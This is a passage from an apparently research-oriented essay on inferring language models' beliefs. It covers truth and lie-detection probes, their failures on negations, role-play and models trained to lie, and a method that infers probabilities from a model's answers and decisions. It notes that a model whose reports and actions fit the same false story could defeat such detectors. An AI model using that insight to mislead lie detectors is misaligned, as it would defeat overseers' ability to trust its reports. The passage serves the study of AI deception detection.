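They therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model and set four requirements for an internal state to count as one. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. An accurate probe can fail the other requirements. They had earlier re-examined a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones more than 80 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added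 statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had probably detected some feature that correlated with truth in the original examples.

Newer probes still have this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight lie-detection probes on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to separate true from false answers, particularly when both came from the same character. A probe that reads a belief correctly may therefore be reading the character's belief rather than the model's.

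Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The detectors that used internal activity or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. A detector that read the models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this was partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about models' beliefs.

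The sceptic can also be answered without finding a belief inside the model. On the interpretationist view in philosophy, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, along with suitable goals, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder apply this idea by testing whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers about that case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social-science experiments) and 16 prompts per case, some to elicit a probability and others a decision.

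For highly capable models, these predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A single stated probability worked more than 90 percent as well as a number inferred from all the other answers, at least for the best models. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet, even if the payoffs were equivalent. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, so some of the contradictions that Pal and colleagues found may be specific to bets and to older models.

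A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the number is a belief, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. The disagreement matters little to an operator who wants to know what an agent will do, since a number that predicts both reports and decisions is useful whatever we call it. It matters more for detecting lies, because if a model's reports and actions are designed to fit the same false story, a number that predicts both will reflect that story rather than what the model believes.

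The database case also differs from the one in these results. Screening a patient doesn't change whether she has kidney disease, so one probability can be enough to explain the decision. The decision to restart a database depends on two probabilities, the outage risk with a restart and the risk without one. The three models that put the event probability at 0.20 should decide differently because they disagree about the restart's effect.

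Smolin and Wilder also tried inferring two numbers per case, but this didn't improve their predictions. If a model acts on a belief about what its own restart will do, the second number should improve predictions in the database case. An evaluator could test this by inferring the risk with and without a restart from the model's forecasts, then checking whether the difference predicts when the model restarts at various stated costs. The test would also have to vary how well restarts work, because the second number would add nothing if restarts had the same effect after every alert.
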